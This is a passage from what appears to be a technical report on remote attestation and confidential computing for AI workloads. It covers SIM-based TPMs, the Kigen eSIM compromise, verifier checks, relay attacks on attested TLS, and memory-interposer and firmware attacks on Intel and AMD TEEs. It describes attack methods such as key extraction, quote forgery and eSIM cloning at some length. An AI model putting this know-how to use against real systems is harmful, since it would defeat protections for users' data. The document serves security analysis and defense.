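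Like a TPM, the card has 24 PCRs and clears them when it loses power. The researchers assigned separate command codes to extending and reading PCRs, and split longer inputs, such as sealed data, across several commands. Boot loaders can't normally communicate with a SIM, so the researchers rewrote each stage of the board's boot loader to send measurements to the card. During startup, only trusted boot code could access the card. Android then took control of it, because calls and text messages depend on it.

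They ran each operation 50 times on the SIM and on a laptop's TPM chip, and reported these averages:

| Operation | SIM (ms) | Laptop TPM (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Extend a PCR | 24 | 21 |
| Read a PCR | 15 | 21 |
| Hash 32 bytes | 72 | 21 |
| Create an elliptic-curve key | 257 | 172 |
| Seal 16 bytes | 588 | 130 |
| Unseal them | 376 | 89 |

The SIM is much slower at sealing, but a camera rarely needs to seal anything. If the camera recorded ten measurements and unsealed one key each time it started, the SIM would take about 0.6 seconds in total, which is fast enough for this use.

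A bigger problem is that the SIM can be removed. Someone who opens the camera can move the SIM to their own board and send it the digests of a clean startup. The SIM then signs a report that the camera is clean and unseals any key tied to those measurements. This resembles the reset attacks on discrete TPMs, but it requires no tampering with wires.

### Tying the card to one device

Chakraborty, Hanzlik and Bugiel propose two ways to make sure that the measurements come from the right device.

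One design routes requests to the SIM through the device's TEE. The manufacturer gives each device a certified key that only the TEE can use. The TEE uses this key to set up an encrypted channel with the SIM, which accepts measurements, signs reports and unseals data only through that channel. The SIM therefore won't work with an attacker's own board, which has no certified key. If the SIM accepts only one particular device's key, it won't work in another genuine device either.

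This remedy gives up some of the original design's advantages. The SIM can't work until the TEE has started, so the boot code has to store the early measurements and pass them on later. An attacker who breaks into the TEE could steal the device's key and impersonate the device. Agreeing on temporary keys before any untrusted software runs would reduce this risk. The accuracy of the record now depends on the TEE and on secure boot. The SIM still adds tamper-resistant storage that the owner can move to another device, but a fixed camera hardly needs that.

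The other remedy is to time the device's reply, a technique called *distance bounding*. Payment terminals use it to check that a bank card is really nearby. Here the roles are reversed, and the card checks the device:

1. The SIM sends a random number to the first boot code that runs.
2. The boot code signs the number with the device's certified key and returns it with the first measurement.
3. The SIM records the measurement only if the signature is valid and the reply arrives within a time limit.

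Only the first measurement needs this check, because each later component has already been measured by the one before it.

The researchers timed 30 replies on their board, restarting it before each one. The replies took between 563 and 894 microseconds. With a limit of 721 microseconds, 83% arrived in time, so a single test would reject a genuine device about one time in six. The researchers therefore suggest running 30 rounds and requiring 14 replies in time. They calculate that a genuine device would then pass more than 99.999% of the time.

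An attacker can beat this test by putting the SIM in an altered camera, forwarding each random number to a second, untouched device, and sending back that device's signed reply. Even the fastest genuine reply leaves the attacker only 158 microseconds for the round trip. Chakraborty, Hanzlik and Bugiel admit that this is feasible, since an ordinary network connection of about 6 megabits per second could be fast enough. They estimate the attacker's chance of success at 0.1% over a connection of about 49 megabits per second.

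That estimate looks far too low. At 49 megabits per second, sending a 55-byte packet each way takes about 18 microseconds. If network equipment brings the total delay to 72 microseconds, the clean device has 649 microseconds to reply. In the test, 52% of the genuine replies were that fast. An attacker who needs only 14 of 30 replies to arrive in time would then succeed nearly four times in five. A stricter limit would stop more attackers but also reject more uncompromised cameras, because the signing time varies by more than the delay a good relay adds.

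The prototype needs a physical card and doesn't work with an eSIM. A soldered eSIM would be harder to move to another device, and the researchers suggest exploring whether one could run a full TPM.

### A dedicated chip for the model

A camera manufacturer can avoid the removable card and the mobile operator by soldering in a secure element. In September 2025 the chipmaker Infineon and the security company Thistle announced such a product for devices that run AI models locally. It combines Infineon's OPTIGA Trust M chip with Thistle's software for secure boot and updates, according to Euro Security's *Strengthening Edge AI Security* (2025).

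Each device has a unique AES-256 encryption key that stays inside the chip and protects the model, even if someone steals the device and takes it apart. Signed updates let the manufacturer trace which model each device has received. The device can also sign the data it collects and label it with the model version running at the time, which would help a city that later trains a new model on footage from its cameras.

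The announcement doesn't explain how the chip decrypts a whole model. The chip probably decrypts only a short key, as a TPM does when it unseals one, and the main processor then uses that key to decrypt the model.

An altered operating system could read the decrypted model from the camera's memory. It could also get false data signed, because the chip signs whatever the camera's software gives it. Both the encryption and the signatures therefore depend on secure boot to keep altered software off the camera.

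### eSIM identities for AI agents

*Trusted Identities for AI Agents* (Barros, 2025) proposes using eSIMs to identify AI agents, programs that act on a company's behalf with some independence. An agent has no SIM slot and may move between servers, so the mobile operator would keep the agent's eSIM profile in secure hardware in its own data centre.

When another service asks the agent to prove its identity, the agent forwards the challenge to a gateway run by the operator. The gateway checks a signed report from the agent's TEE and compares the measurements in it with an approved list. It also applies limits, such as a maximum number of requests per minute. If all the checks pass, the secure hardware computes the response and the agent sends it on without holding the key. The operator can log each use and cut off a compromised agent immediately.

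The TEE shows which software is running. Any key service that checks attestation reports could do the rest, much as the key services for encrypted model weights already do. The eSIM adds the operators' existing systems for issuing and cancelling identities, which work across networks and countries, but it also requires everyone to trust the operator. The operator holds a copy of an ordinary SIM key and could produce the agent's responses itself, which weakens Barros's claim that the logs would give proof nobody could deny.

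The proposal has no prototype. Current eSIM standards tie each profile to the serial number of a physical chip, and mobile network standards assume that the device has a radio modem. Barros acknowledges that the standards bodies would have to change both sets of standards.

### The Kigen compromise

In 2025 researchers broke into an eSIM chip that had passed the industry's security certification. The chip ran software from Kigen, a company that claims more than two billion SIMs. Security Explorations' *eSIM security* describes the attack, which started with a weakness in how Java Card keeps applets apart.

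Java Card relies on bytecode verification, a check that an applet won't, for example, treat a number as a memory address. Many card chips are too small to run this check, so someone has to run it elsewhere before loading the applet. The chip accepts any applet loaded with the right keys. Welte explains that this was reasonable for bank cards and ordinary SIMs, where one issuer held the keys and wanted the card to be secure. On an eSIM, every operator with a profile on the chip can load applets, and any of them could skip the check.

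The researchers installed an unverified applet without an operator's help, using the publicly known loading keys in the industry's standard test profile. The applet confused two types of data, which gave it access to the chip's memory. Kigen had added its own checks against this, but Security Explorations found more than 100 places where they failed.

The applet extracted the private key that identifies the chip to the operators' download servers. With that key, the researchers' software could pose as a genuine eSIM without the chip. It downloaded readable profiles, including the operators' secret keys, from AT&T, Vodafone, Orange, China Mobile and others. The researchers used only subscriptions they had bought themselves. The servers didn't react when one chip collected profiles from operators in several countries.

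They also copied one Orange Poland profile onto two chips and put the chips in two phones. When the second phone came on, it received the subscriber's calls and text messages, and the first phone stopped receiving them without any warning. They confirmed that a cloned eSIM could be used to get past Gmail's text-message login codes.

Kigen paid the researchers $30,000 and sent a patch to millions of eSIMs. Kigen's *Patches Distributed and All Customers Notified* (2025) attributes the problem to the test profile. It says that most eSIMs are not vulnerable and that an attacker needs publicly known keys and physical access to the chip. The need for physical access gives the city little protection, because anyone with a ladder can reach the camera.

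Security Explorations disputes that account. It considers the Java Card flaws the real cause and the test profile only one way to deliver the applet. It also doesn't rule out an attack over the air by someone who knows the keys. In July 2025 it found the same flaws in another card with a different version of Kigen's software. Later that month it reported another problem that could let an attacker overwrite the chip's firmware without installing an applet. More than four weeks later, it had received no reply.

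GSMA's *Preventing the misuse of an eUICC Profile* (2025) partly supports the researchers. It says the attack worked because the keys were known, and would have worked with any other profile whose keys an attacker knew. It tells operators to keep their loading keys confidential and to verify every applet, and tells device makers to remove old test profiles. The new version of the test profile leaves out the loading keys or uses random ones.

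These measures still rely on every operator to follow the rules. As of July 2025, 44 accredited sites could send profiles to eSIMs, and 74 could create chip identities. According to Welte, the only real solutions are to require every eSIM to verify applets on the chip or to remove Java Card from eSIMs. The second option would also remove IoT SAFE, which is a Java Card applet. Some chips have partial defences. An eSIM from Giesecke+Devrient accepted the researchers' test applet, but its memory layout blocked the attack that had worked on Kigen's.

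For anyone who relies on eSIMs to identify devices, the stolen key may matter more than the flaw that exposed it. A certificate is supposed to show that a key is inside a tamper-resistant chip, but this one still worked after the key was extracted. Security Explorations doesn't know whether Kigen revoked any certificates. Revoking them all would mean issuing millions of replacements and installing each one on its chip. Kigen's certificates were valid for 100 years, so they won't expire soon.

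If the city uses IoT SAFE on an eSIM, it is trusting the chip's maker, its own operator and every other operator with a profile on the chip, because a malicious applet could read the camera's key out of memory. The city can reduce that risk by allowing only one profile on each chip, removing any test profile, and asking its operator for evidence that it verifies applets. It can also give each camera a separate key, so one stolen key exposes only one camera.

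### Attacks from the SIM on the device

A compromised SIM can also attack the camera it sits in. *CATana* (Lisowski, Covic and Muench, 2026) examined a feature that lets a SIM ask a device to run modem control commands, known as AT commands. The researchers tested 18 smartphones and eight modules for connected equipment. Nine of these 26 devices carried out the SIM's commands, and the researchers found four vulnerabilities. Depending on the device, a hostile SIM could read files, run its own commands, force the connection down to the older, less secure 2G network, or shut the device down.

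University of Birmingham's *Researchers show how malicious SIM cards can hijack smartphones* (2026) notes that commands from a malicious SIM could also reopen debugging interfaces that a manufacturer had closed. This is especially worrying for equipment such as a camera, which may offer attackers few other ways in. An attacker could swap the SIM, compromise the operator that manages it, exploit a bug in its software, or tamper with it before delivery.

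Chip and device makers have since released software updates and safer settings. Lisowski, Covic and Muench recommend that manufacturers restrict the feature, phase it out or switch it off. The city can ask for a modem that ignores AT commands from the SIM, and can test one camera with a programmable SIM before buying the rest.

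## How a verifier judges the signed evidence

A signed report protects nobody until a verifier checks it and someone acts on the result. Suppose a customer is about to send medical records to the model on the rented server, which runs in an Intel TDX confidential VM. The customer's software sends a nonce and gets back a quote, a set of certificates and a log of what the VM has loaded. It then makes these checks:

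| Check | What the software does | What it catches |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate chain | Follows the certificates from the key that signed the quote up to an Intel root key it already stores | A quote from an emulator or a home-made key |
| Revocation | Looks for those certificates on Intel's lists of withdrawn ones | Genuine keys that Intel no longer trusts, for example after a leak |
| Signature | Verifies it over the whole quote | Changes to the quote after signing |
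| Nonce | Hashes its nonce with the VM's public key and compares the result with the quote's data field | An old quote, or a public key that the host has swapped |
| Firmware version | Compares the processor's firmware and the TDX module with a minimum version | A genuine machine with a known security hole |
| Measurements | Replays the log, compares the totals with the signed registers, and looks up each entry among the reference values | An altered kernel, inference server or set of weights |
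| Policy | Confirms that debug mode is off and that the customer's other conditions hold | Approved software in an unsafe configuration |

The verifier then issues a result, which can be more detailed than pass or fail. If the only problem is that the firmware is one version behind, the customer might still send public documents to the server but hold back the medical records.

A verifier has to treat a missing value as a failed check. In August 2026 Cocos AI, a platform for confidential AI computing, published an advisory that its own verifier could accept AMD evidence whose data field was empty or absent, which left the evidence with no link to the request. The flaw scored 9.1 out of 10 for severity, according to *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, an individual draft submitted to the IETF by Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026).

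The firmware check works only if a machine can't report a false firmware version. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) explains that AMD processors prevent this by deriving the signing key from a secret in the chip and the firmware's version numbers, so a machine that goes back to old firmware also goes back to the old key.

Meta's Private Processing system runs AI features, such as summaries of WhatsApp messages, on confidential VMs designed to keep Meta from seeing inside them. The phone app is the verifier. It has AMD's root key, the revocation lists and the minimum firmware versions built in, so an attacker can't feed it false ones over the network. But if the user never updates the app, it will keep accepting firmware that AMD has since found to be flawed.

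### Where the reference values come from

If the kernel's digest in the quote matches the one on a list that the provider sent the customer, the customer learns that the provider is running the kernel it listed, but not whether that kernel copies prompts to a hidden file. To find that out, someone has to read the source code and check that the kernel with that digest was built from it.

A signed manifest supplies the digest and the name of its publisher, and a reproducible build links the digest to source code. The build helps only if the code is public and somebody has reviewed it.

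A *transparency log* is a public, append-only list of digests, usually run by a third party. The client refuses any software whose digest isn't in the log. A company could still build a version that spies on one user, but it would have to publish that version's digest in the log, where outsiders could see it and ask what it is. According to Unmitigated Risk, Apple logs every production build of its Private Cloud Compute, which also runs AI requests from phones, and devices connect only to machines whose measurements match the log.

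Cloudflare keeps Meta's log and signs a timestamped proof for each digest, which Meta's servers have to include in their evidence. Meta promises to release the logged programs to eligible researchers, but it keeps the models and system prompts private. A researcher could therefore see that Meta had logged a new system prompt without knowing what had changed in it. Cloudflare's log is a simple list. A Merkle tree would let outsiders check mathematically that nobody had rewritten old entries, but with a list they have to trust Cloudflare or keep their own copies.

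Reference values also need an expiry date, or the verifier will keep accepting every old version. Meta's proofs for VM images expire after weeks, and those for models after months. For emergencies, Meta publishes a list of withdrawn items every three hours, with a signature valid for 24 hours. A server that went on presenting an old list could probably keep running a withdrawn version for up to a day.

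Keeping the list of reference values complete is hard. Unmitigated Risk's *What Is Confidential Computing, What It Isn’t* argues that TPM-based checks need reference values for every combination of firmware, boot loader, kernel and settings in a mixed fleet, and that the infrastructure for this largely doesn't exist. Replaying the event log makes the problem smaller, because the verifier can check each component separately. Five firmware versions, four boot loaders and ten kernels can be combined in 200 ways, but the verifier needs only 19 digests. Someone still has to collect these from several suppliers and keep them up to date.

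Software that generates reference values can have bugs too. Edgeless Systems makes Contrast, which runs Kubernetes containers in confidential VMs and generates the policies that define which container images are acceptable. In August 2026 the company disclosed that these policies didn't detect every substituted image. Sardar and colleagues list the flaw as critical.

### Who runs the verifier

RFC 9334 describes two ways to get evidence to a verifier. In the *background-check* model, the server sends its evidence to the customer, who passes it to a verifier. In the *passport* model, the server sends its evidence directly to the verifier, receives a signed result, and presents that result to each customer. The passport model saves work when thousands of customers use one server, but the result can become outdated while the server holds it, so it needs a short expiry time.

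The customer has the most control when the verifier runs on the customer's own computer, as it does with Cocos AI. *TLS and TEEs*, by Miladinovic, Djukic and Oina, describes a policy file in which each user lists the acceptable register values, firmware versions and identifiers of individual chips. But each user has to get those values right.

A processor maker can also run the verification service. Intel's is called Trust Authority, and SCRT Labs has included it in SecretVM, its confidential VM product, since May 2026. Secret Network Foundation's *Verification by Default* (2026) presents Intel as an independent party with no operational stake in the customer's workload. Using Intel's service does remove the host from signing the results. But Intel also makes the processor it is judging, and by default it applies a policy from SCRT Labs, which supplies the platform. Customers who want an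 independent judgment can set their own policy.

A cloud provider's verifier suits a customer who mainly fears outside hackers, but not one who distrusts the provider. The provider may also control the keys that a verifier relies on. *Security Considerations for Confidential Computing* (Sardar, 2025) asks who owns the seed of the endorsement key in Azure's virtual TPMs, and who signs that key. If the provider does both, even a verifier in the customer's own office depends on the provider's honesty.

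An outside auditor avoids both conflicts of interest, but it is one more organisation to trust and pay, and an outage there stops verification for everyone who depends on it.

### An honest answer from the wrong machine

A quote can pass every check in the table and still describe a different computer from the one the customer is talking to. In 2008 Bryan Parno called this the cuckoo attack. Malicious software on the machine being checked forwards the verifier's challenge to a genuine TPM in another machine, which the attacker keeps in an approved state. That TPM signs an accurate report about its own machine, and the malware sends the report to the verifier. The nonce is fresh because the TPM signed the report in response to this challenge.

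*PRA-TLS* (2026) describes a current version of the relay attack. A program inside a TEE needs evidence about the application it serves, but its requests have to pass through that application. An attacker who has taken over the application can forward each request to a clean machine and return that machine's answer.

The simplest remedy is for the verifier to know in advance which key belongs to which machine. If the city records each camera's attestation key at installation, an answer from a different camera will carry the wrong signature. simTPM tried timing the reply instead, which is a weaker substitute. A cloud customer rarely knows which chip to expect. The provider could supply a list, but that wouldn't protect the customer against the provider's own staff.

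For a server, the usual approach is to tie the evidence to the encrypted connection. *Separate but Together*, by Weinhold, Sardar and colleagues, states the goal as a guarantee that the channel ends inside the TEE. Protocols that attempt this on top of TLS are called *attested TLS*, and serious weaknesses in them came to light in 2026.

### Seven ways to tie a report to a connection

When a TLS connection opens, the client sends a fresh public value $g^x$ and the server answers with its own, $g^y$. Each side combines its own secret with the other's public value to get $g^{xy}$, then derives the connection's encryption keys from it. The server also signs the exchange with its certificate's private key.

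Many attested TLS designs send the evidence during the TLS handshake. The server puts a value into the report's data field to link the report to the connection. In *Intra-handshake.fail (CVE-2026-33697)*, Sardar, Dubeyko and Jacquet (2026) examined seven candidates for this value with ProVerif, a program that searches a mathematical model of a protocol for attacks.

| | Value in the data field | Who used it |
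|---|---|---|
| 1 | The random number in the client's first TLS message | Meta's Private Processing, before a revision |
| 2 | A separate nonce for attestation | |
| 3 | The "early exporter", a value computed from the client's first message | |
| 4 | The server's public key | |
| 5 | 2 and 3 together | |
| 6 | 2 and 4 together | Cocos AI, Edgeless Systems' Contrast, a Confidential Computing Consortium prototype, Meta's revised design |
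| 7 | 2, 3 and 4 together | An IETF draft |

All seven failed against relay attacks because none includes the secret $g^{xy}$ or anything derived from it. But some of the attacks are much harder than others.

Candidates 1, 2, 3 and 5 depend only on what the customer sent. An attacker between the customer and the server forwards the customer's first message to a genuine confidential VM and receives valid evidence. The attacker then completes the handshake with the customer using its own $g^y$. The evidence passes verification, and the customer encrypts the medical records with a key the attacker holds.

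If the data field contains the server's public key, the attacker also needs the matching private key, because the customer expects a signature made with it. The key could leak through a bug in the VM's software or because someone supplied it from outside the VM. It might also be guessable, because some AMD Zen 5 processors could return insufficiently random values while signalling success. An attacker who has the key signs their own $g^y$ with it, and the customer can't tell that it didn't come from the server.

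Once an attacker has the private key, candidates 4, 6 and 7 are roughly as strong as normal TLS, since a stolen key defeats an ordinary website in much the same way. This is disappointing for a protocol meant to add protection to TLS, but it is far from no protection. Miladinovic and colleagues accept the finding but point out that the attacker must first break the TEE's isolation. Cocos AI also makes a new key for every connection, so the attacker would have to steal it during a handshake.

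*Diversion* is a separate problem, in which the attacker steers the connection to a different genuine machine. In *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026) trace it to Intel's original design, described in *Integrating Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* (2018). That design embedded the evidence in the server's certificate to avoid changes to the TLS software. The evidence then replaced the ordinary certificate, which shows whose server it is. The customer therefore learns that some machine runs the approved software, but not that it belongs to the right company.

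If the other machine is running the approved software in a sound TEE, the harm may be small. *TEE Anchor* (2026) argues that diversion matters when the attacker can physically tamper with the other machine, for example in their own workshop. It proposes that an organisation vouch for its own machines, so that a customer can reject anyone else's. Meta's log could be used in a similar way, since it covers the identities of authorised hosts and the certificates of individual processors. Checking a normal certificate alongside the evidence would also help.

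### Vendor replies and repairs

CVE-2026-33697 is the public record of the relay flaw, with a severity of 7.5. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* mentions it together with Meta and Edgeless Systems, but OpenCVE's *CVE-2026-33697* (2026) lists only Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2. The OpenCVE entry recorded no known exploitation when it appeared in March 2026. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-28509* (2026) classes the attack as complex and requiring local access to the machine.

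Sardar and colleagues compare that 7.5 with scores of 2.5 to 5.9 for several attacks on processors, and conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The comparison is shaky because different bodies assign the scores, some of the best-known hardware attacks have none, and an attacker may well need a hardware attack to get the key that the relay depends on. Van Lare (2026), in *The Attested TLS Flaw Is Real*, argues instead that the flaw lies in one way of binding evidence to a connection and leaves the hardware's own guarantees intact. Van Lare's employer, Anjuna, sells a product that it says avoids the flaw, but the argument seems right on this point.

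The companies reacted differently:

- Cocos AI plans to add a value from the handshake to the server's signature, and to look into sending evidence after the handshake.
- Privasys, which makes a similar product, archived its old code in September 2026 and moved to evidence after the handshake.
- Edgeless Systems published an advisory in July. Sardar and colleagues still considered Contrast and Meta's system vulnerable in September.
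- Meta's October 2026 white paper still describes evidence that covers the server's public key and the client's nonce, which is the sixth candidate.

The security company Trail of Bits had reviewed Meta's system in 2025, but Sardar (2026) notes that the review missed the flaw and used no formal methods. The review did consider stolen keys, since Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2026) lists extraction of the attested TLS key among its threat scenarios.

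The IETF's SEAT working group is writing a standard and, according to SC Media, building formal verification into the process. One vulnerable draft was withdrawn by its authors in July 2026. Sardar and colleagues want the group to drop evidence sent during the handshake. They find that such evidence can at best cover the key that encrypts the client's last handshake message, but the medical records are encrypted with a later key that doesn't exist when the server sends its evidence.

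In *post-handshake attestation*, the server sends evidence tied to the connection after the handshake is complete. A client that wants to repeat the check during a long connection needs this mechanism anyway, which is the strongest argument for supporting only this one. The connection can carry application data before the client has checked the evidence, so the client's software must hold back anything confidential until the evidence passes.

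*Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) proposes a system called TLSLatch, which puts a hash of the server's $g^y$ into the evidence:

$$b = H(\mathrm{Encode}(\text{server-role tag}, \text{group}, g^y))$$

The client computes the same hash from the $g^y$ it received, so the hashes won't match if an attacker has substituted another value. An attacker with a stolen certificate key would therefore also need the secret $y$. The server's software needs no changes, but TLSLatch must ensure that the $g^y$ it attests comes from a live connection inside the VM. Sardar and colleagues argue that only a secret known to both sides can stop relays. The public value $g^y$ doesn't meet that condition, though it seems to block the attacks above. A formal model would be a good way to settle this disagreement.

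### How often to check, and what to do about a failure

A customer of the rented server can ask for new evidence with every connection, as WhatsApp does. The camera keeps one connection open for months, so the city has to choose how often to ask for it. If somebody restarts the camera with altered software, a daily check leaves false counts undetected for 12 hours on average, and an hourly check for 30 minutes. The verifier should also store the TPM's count of restarts. Otherwise an attacker could run altered software overnight and restore the original before the morning check without being detected.

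Repeated checks catch restarts, software that has expired since the last check, and any files that the operating system measures as it runs, but not weights that an attacker has altered in memory.

The response to a failure can be automatic. Key release, which ANSSI recommends for sensitive data, blocks a failing server without a human decision. In Meta's system, the VM shuts down if a GPU fails its check. Automatic responses suit a service with many interchangeable servers, where the work moves to another server.

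If the control centre blocks the camera, it loses the camera's traffic counts, but it could run the traffic lights on a fixed schedule until a technician arrives. It could also isolate the camera, letting it contact only the update server so that it can receive a repair. An alert alone makes sense for mild failures, such as firmware that is a week out of date. A camera that doesn't answer may just have a bad mobile signal, but the control centre can't keep trusting it indefinitely, or an attacker could avoid detection by blocking the checks.

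In practice, how long these checks stay in use depends on how often they raise false alarms. Suppose the city has 1,000 cameras and checks each one daily, and one check in 1,000 fails for a harmless reason. That produces about 365 false alarms a year. If real tampering happens twice a year, roughly one alarm in 180 is genuine, and the staff will learn to ignore them. An update that nobody has added to the verifier's reference values is worse, because all 1,000 cameras fail on the same day.

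The city can avoid most of these alarms by adding the new reference values before the update goes out, updating a few cameras first, and accepting both old and new versions until the rest are updated. It then has to remove the old values from the list on a fixed date.

### What the ETSI standards ask for

ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) is a European standard that national standards bodies had to adopt by 30 September 2026. Several of its provisions are relevant to a verifier's work, although it doesn't mention TPMs, TEEs or remote attestation. ETSI uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations.

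| Provision | Wording | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 5.2.1-2 | Shall | Have processes and tools to track, authenticate, version and secure AI assets |
| 5.2.1-3.1 | Should | Be able to restore a known good state |
| 5.2.2-5 | Shall | Create, test and maintain plans for incidents and recovery |
| 5.2.4-1.2 | Shall | Release cryptographic hashes of model components that other parties receive |
| 5.2.4-3 | Should | Keep an audit log of changes to system prompts and other model configuration |
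| 5.4.2-1 | Shall | Log system and user actions for compliance, investigations and repairs |

Provision 5.2.4-1.2 is the most useful of these because it obliges developers to supply reference values, but only for components that they make available to others. A company that downloads a model for its rented server can therefore expect hashes, but a customer who only sends prompts to somebody else's private model can't. The standard also doesn't specify who compares the hashes, when, or on which machine, so a company could meet it with a check that an attacker in control of the operating system can fake.

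ETSI's specification TS 104 033 covers the underlying computing platform. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* reports that it calls for secure boot support, bans remote access to root-level accounts, and requires protected logs for later investigation. Its security services include decryption tied to particular hardware and a *Model Bill of Materials*, a verifiable record of how a model was developed and trained. Such a record could give a verifier a documented history of the model's weights, which a digest alone does not provide.

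## Trust assumptions and the attacks that have broken them

A verifier can carry out every check correctly and still accept a false report, because a quote can't prove that the hardware behind it works as its maker describes. A customer who accepts a report from the rented server's TEE is assuming five things:

- The maker issued the keys honestly and guarded them. A certificate from Intel or AMD means something only if the matching private key exists inside one genuine chip and nowhere else.
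- The element's hardware and firmware are correct. The processor really does keep the provider's software out, and the code that signs reports puts the true measurements into them.
- Nobody with physical access interferes with the machine.
- Memory contents are current. When the processor reads protected memory, it gets the last value it wrote there, not an older one.
- The maker revokes compromised keys in time, and verifiers act on the revocation before an attacker can use the keys.

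Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers broke four of these assumptions on server processors, and their attacks also showed why it is hard to rely on quick revocation. None of the attacks involved a dishonest manufacturer, but a customer can't rule one out. Intel or AMD could certify a key that exists only in software, and quotes signed with it would pass every check. A government with authority over either company could order it to do this.

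### Attacks on the memory connection in 2025

A server's memory sits on modules that plug into the motherboard, and data travels from the processor to these modules over exposed wires. A TEE encrypts the data first, so an attacker who fits a small circuit board, called an *interposer*, between a module and its socket sees only encrypted traffic. Three attacks published in the autumn of 2025 showed that this access can be enough to break a TEE's protections.

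Researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham built Battering RAM, an attack using a device that KU Leuven says costs less than 50 euros. The device is inactive at first, then redirects protected addresses to locations the attacker controls, which lets the attacker corrupt encrypted memory or restore its old contents (The Hacker News, 2025). The attack gave full read and write access to protected memory on Intel's SGX and also broke AMD's SEV-SNP, but it worked only on servers with DDR4, the older type of memory. BadRAM, an earlier attack on AMD, needed only about $10 of equipment. SecurityWeek reports that Battering RAM gets past the newer defences.

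WireTap, an attack by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, passively observes memory traffic. Intel's server processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. If a program repeatedly writes either "yes" or "no" to one address, an eavesdropper who learns which ciphertext stands for which word can read every later message without decrypting it. The researchers used this to recover the private key of the quoting enclave, the program that signs an Intel machine's reports. The equipment cost less than $1,000 second-hand, according to SecurityWeek.

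*TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026), from an overlapping team, extended the method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment at around $170,000, but *TEE.fail* shows that a hobbyist can do it for under $1,000 with tweezers, a soldering iron and outdated test equipment. The attacker also has to control the operating system. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, mentions that the attack takes three minutes, while a forum post, *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, puts it at about fifteen.

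The team extracted the key that identifies an individual Intel processor, which Intel uses to vouch for the machine's reports. They used it to certify their own signing keys, which let them sign any SGX or TDX report on any computer, even one without a TEE. According to the forum post, they forged a TDX quote with nonsense in its measurement fields, and it still verified as UpToDate, Intel's highest level of trust.

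An attacker with an interposer can also extract an application's secrets directly, without attacking attestation. On Secret Network, a blockchain for private contracts, all the validating machines share one master key. The team extracted a private key from one machine's enclave, which was enough to get the master key. On AMD's Zen 5 processors, they extracted signing keys from a program in a confidential VM despite ciphertext hiding, which stops the hypervisor from reading encrypted memory but doesn't stop an interposer from reading it on the memory bus. When The Hacker News (2025) covered TEE.fail, there was no known use of it in a real attack.

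### A genuine NVIDIA report from another computer

The customer renting the server also relies on evidence from an NVIDIA GPU. In TEE.fail, Chuang and colleagues got around this check without breaking the GPU. They presented an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, while their workloads ran without any TEE protection. Their demonstrations included a notebook server and a front end for a language model.

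Normally, measured software in the confidential VM prevents this kind of swap by checking the GPU before loading the model. But the customer's only evidence that this software ran is the VM's Intel quote. An attacker who can forge the quote can claim that the check took place, and NVIDIA's signature then proves only that a genuine GPU exists somewhere. The GPU's own attestation therefore doesn't give the customer independent evidence about the server.

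### DDRop and out-of-date memory

The encryption in current server TEEs lets a processor confirm that memory is encrypted, but not that it holds the latest value. De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, compare this memory to a locked notebook without page numbers or dates. If someone stops the owner from adding a line, the old text still reads normally.

An attack disclosed in September 2026 uses an interposer that drops chosen writes to memory, so the processor later reads old data as if it were new. The parts cost $159 per device when ten are built, excluding research and labour. The attacker needs control of the hypervisor and BIOS (the server's startup firmware) and one brief visit to install the device, after which they do everything in software. The device runs at the memory's full speed, whereas the TEE.fail equipment had to slow the memory down, which made it easier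 to notice.

On Intel TDX, the attacker's capabilities depend on the memory protection mode. In the default mode, *logical integrity*, the researchers accessed other VMs' memory. They could switch a victim's VM into debug mode, with a 50% chance of success per attempt, and copy its memory in plaintext. They then restored the original data, and the victim's attestation status showed no change.

Intel's optional *cryptographic integrity* mode blocks that attack, but not a second one. In the second attack, the attacker starts their own VM, with any backdoor they like, and overwrites its launch measurement with that of a legitimate VM. The TDX module then returns a valid report containing the false measurement.

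An attacker who can fake the launch measurement can also fake the rest of the report. Software inside the VM measures the kernel and the weights, and backdoored software can submit the approved digests instead. A verifier would see the expected launch measurement, a log that replays correctly and a genuine signature.

The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) reports that DDRop is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system as well as read from it. AMD's SEV-SNP also lacks a freshness check, but SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports a more limited effect there. The researchers have published their designs and code, and say a simple software patch isn't feasible.

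A key stolen with TEE.fail works anywhere, but Intel can revoke it if it finds out about the theft. With DDRop, the attacker has to use the machine that contains the interposer, but no key leaks, so Intel has none to revoke.

### Breaking AMD's protection from software

Some attacks work without opening the server's case. SEV-SNP records each memory page's owner and permissions in a table, which AMD's security processor fills in while the server starts. Mior, an attack by a team at ETH Zurich, interferes with that step so that startup finishes without an error but leaves part of the table unprotected. The hypervisor can then rewrite the protections recorded in the table.

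*Mior* (2026) calls this a software-only attack. It requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a plug-in device such as a graphics card. AI servers already have graphics cards, so the attacker may not need to buy any hardware.

The team used this access to turn on debugging for a confidential VM that had it disabled, then read and changed the VM's memory with AMD's debugging commands. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that this worked in all 1,000 attempts. The team also copied a harmless VM's measurement into a malicious VM, and the security processor signed reports that described the harmless one.

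Both tests succeeded with ciphertext hiding turned on. The team tested a single processor, a Zen 5 EPYC 9135, and considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips potentially affected. They had to modify the BIOS to run the attack, but AMD's threat model assumes the BIOS is hostile because the provider controls it. AMD lists security firmware dated 12 August 2026 against Mior and planned to give server makers the platform firmware in December.

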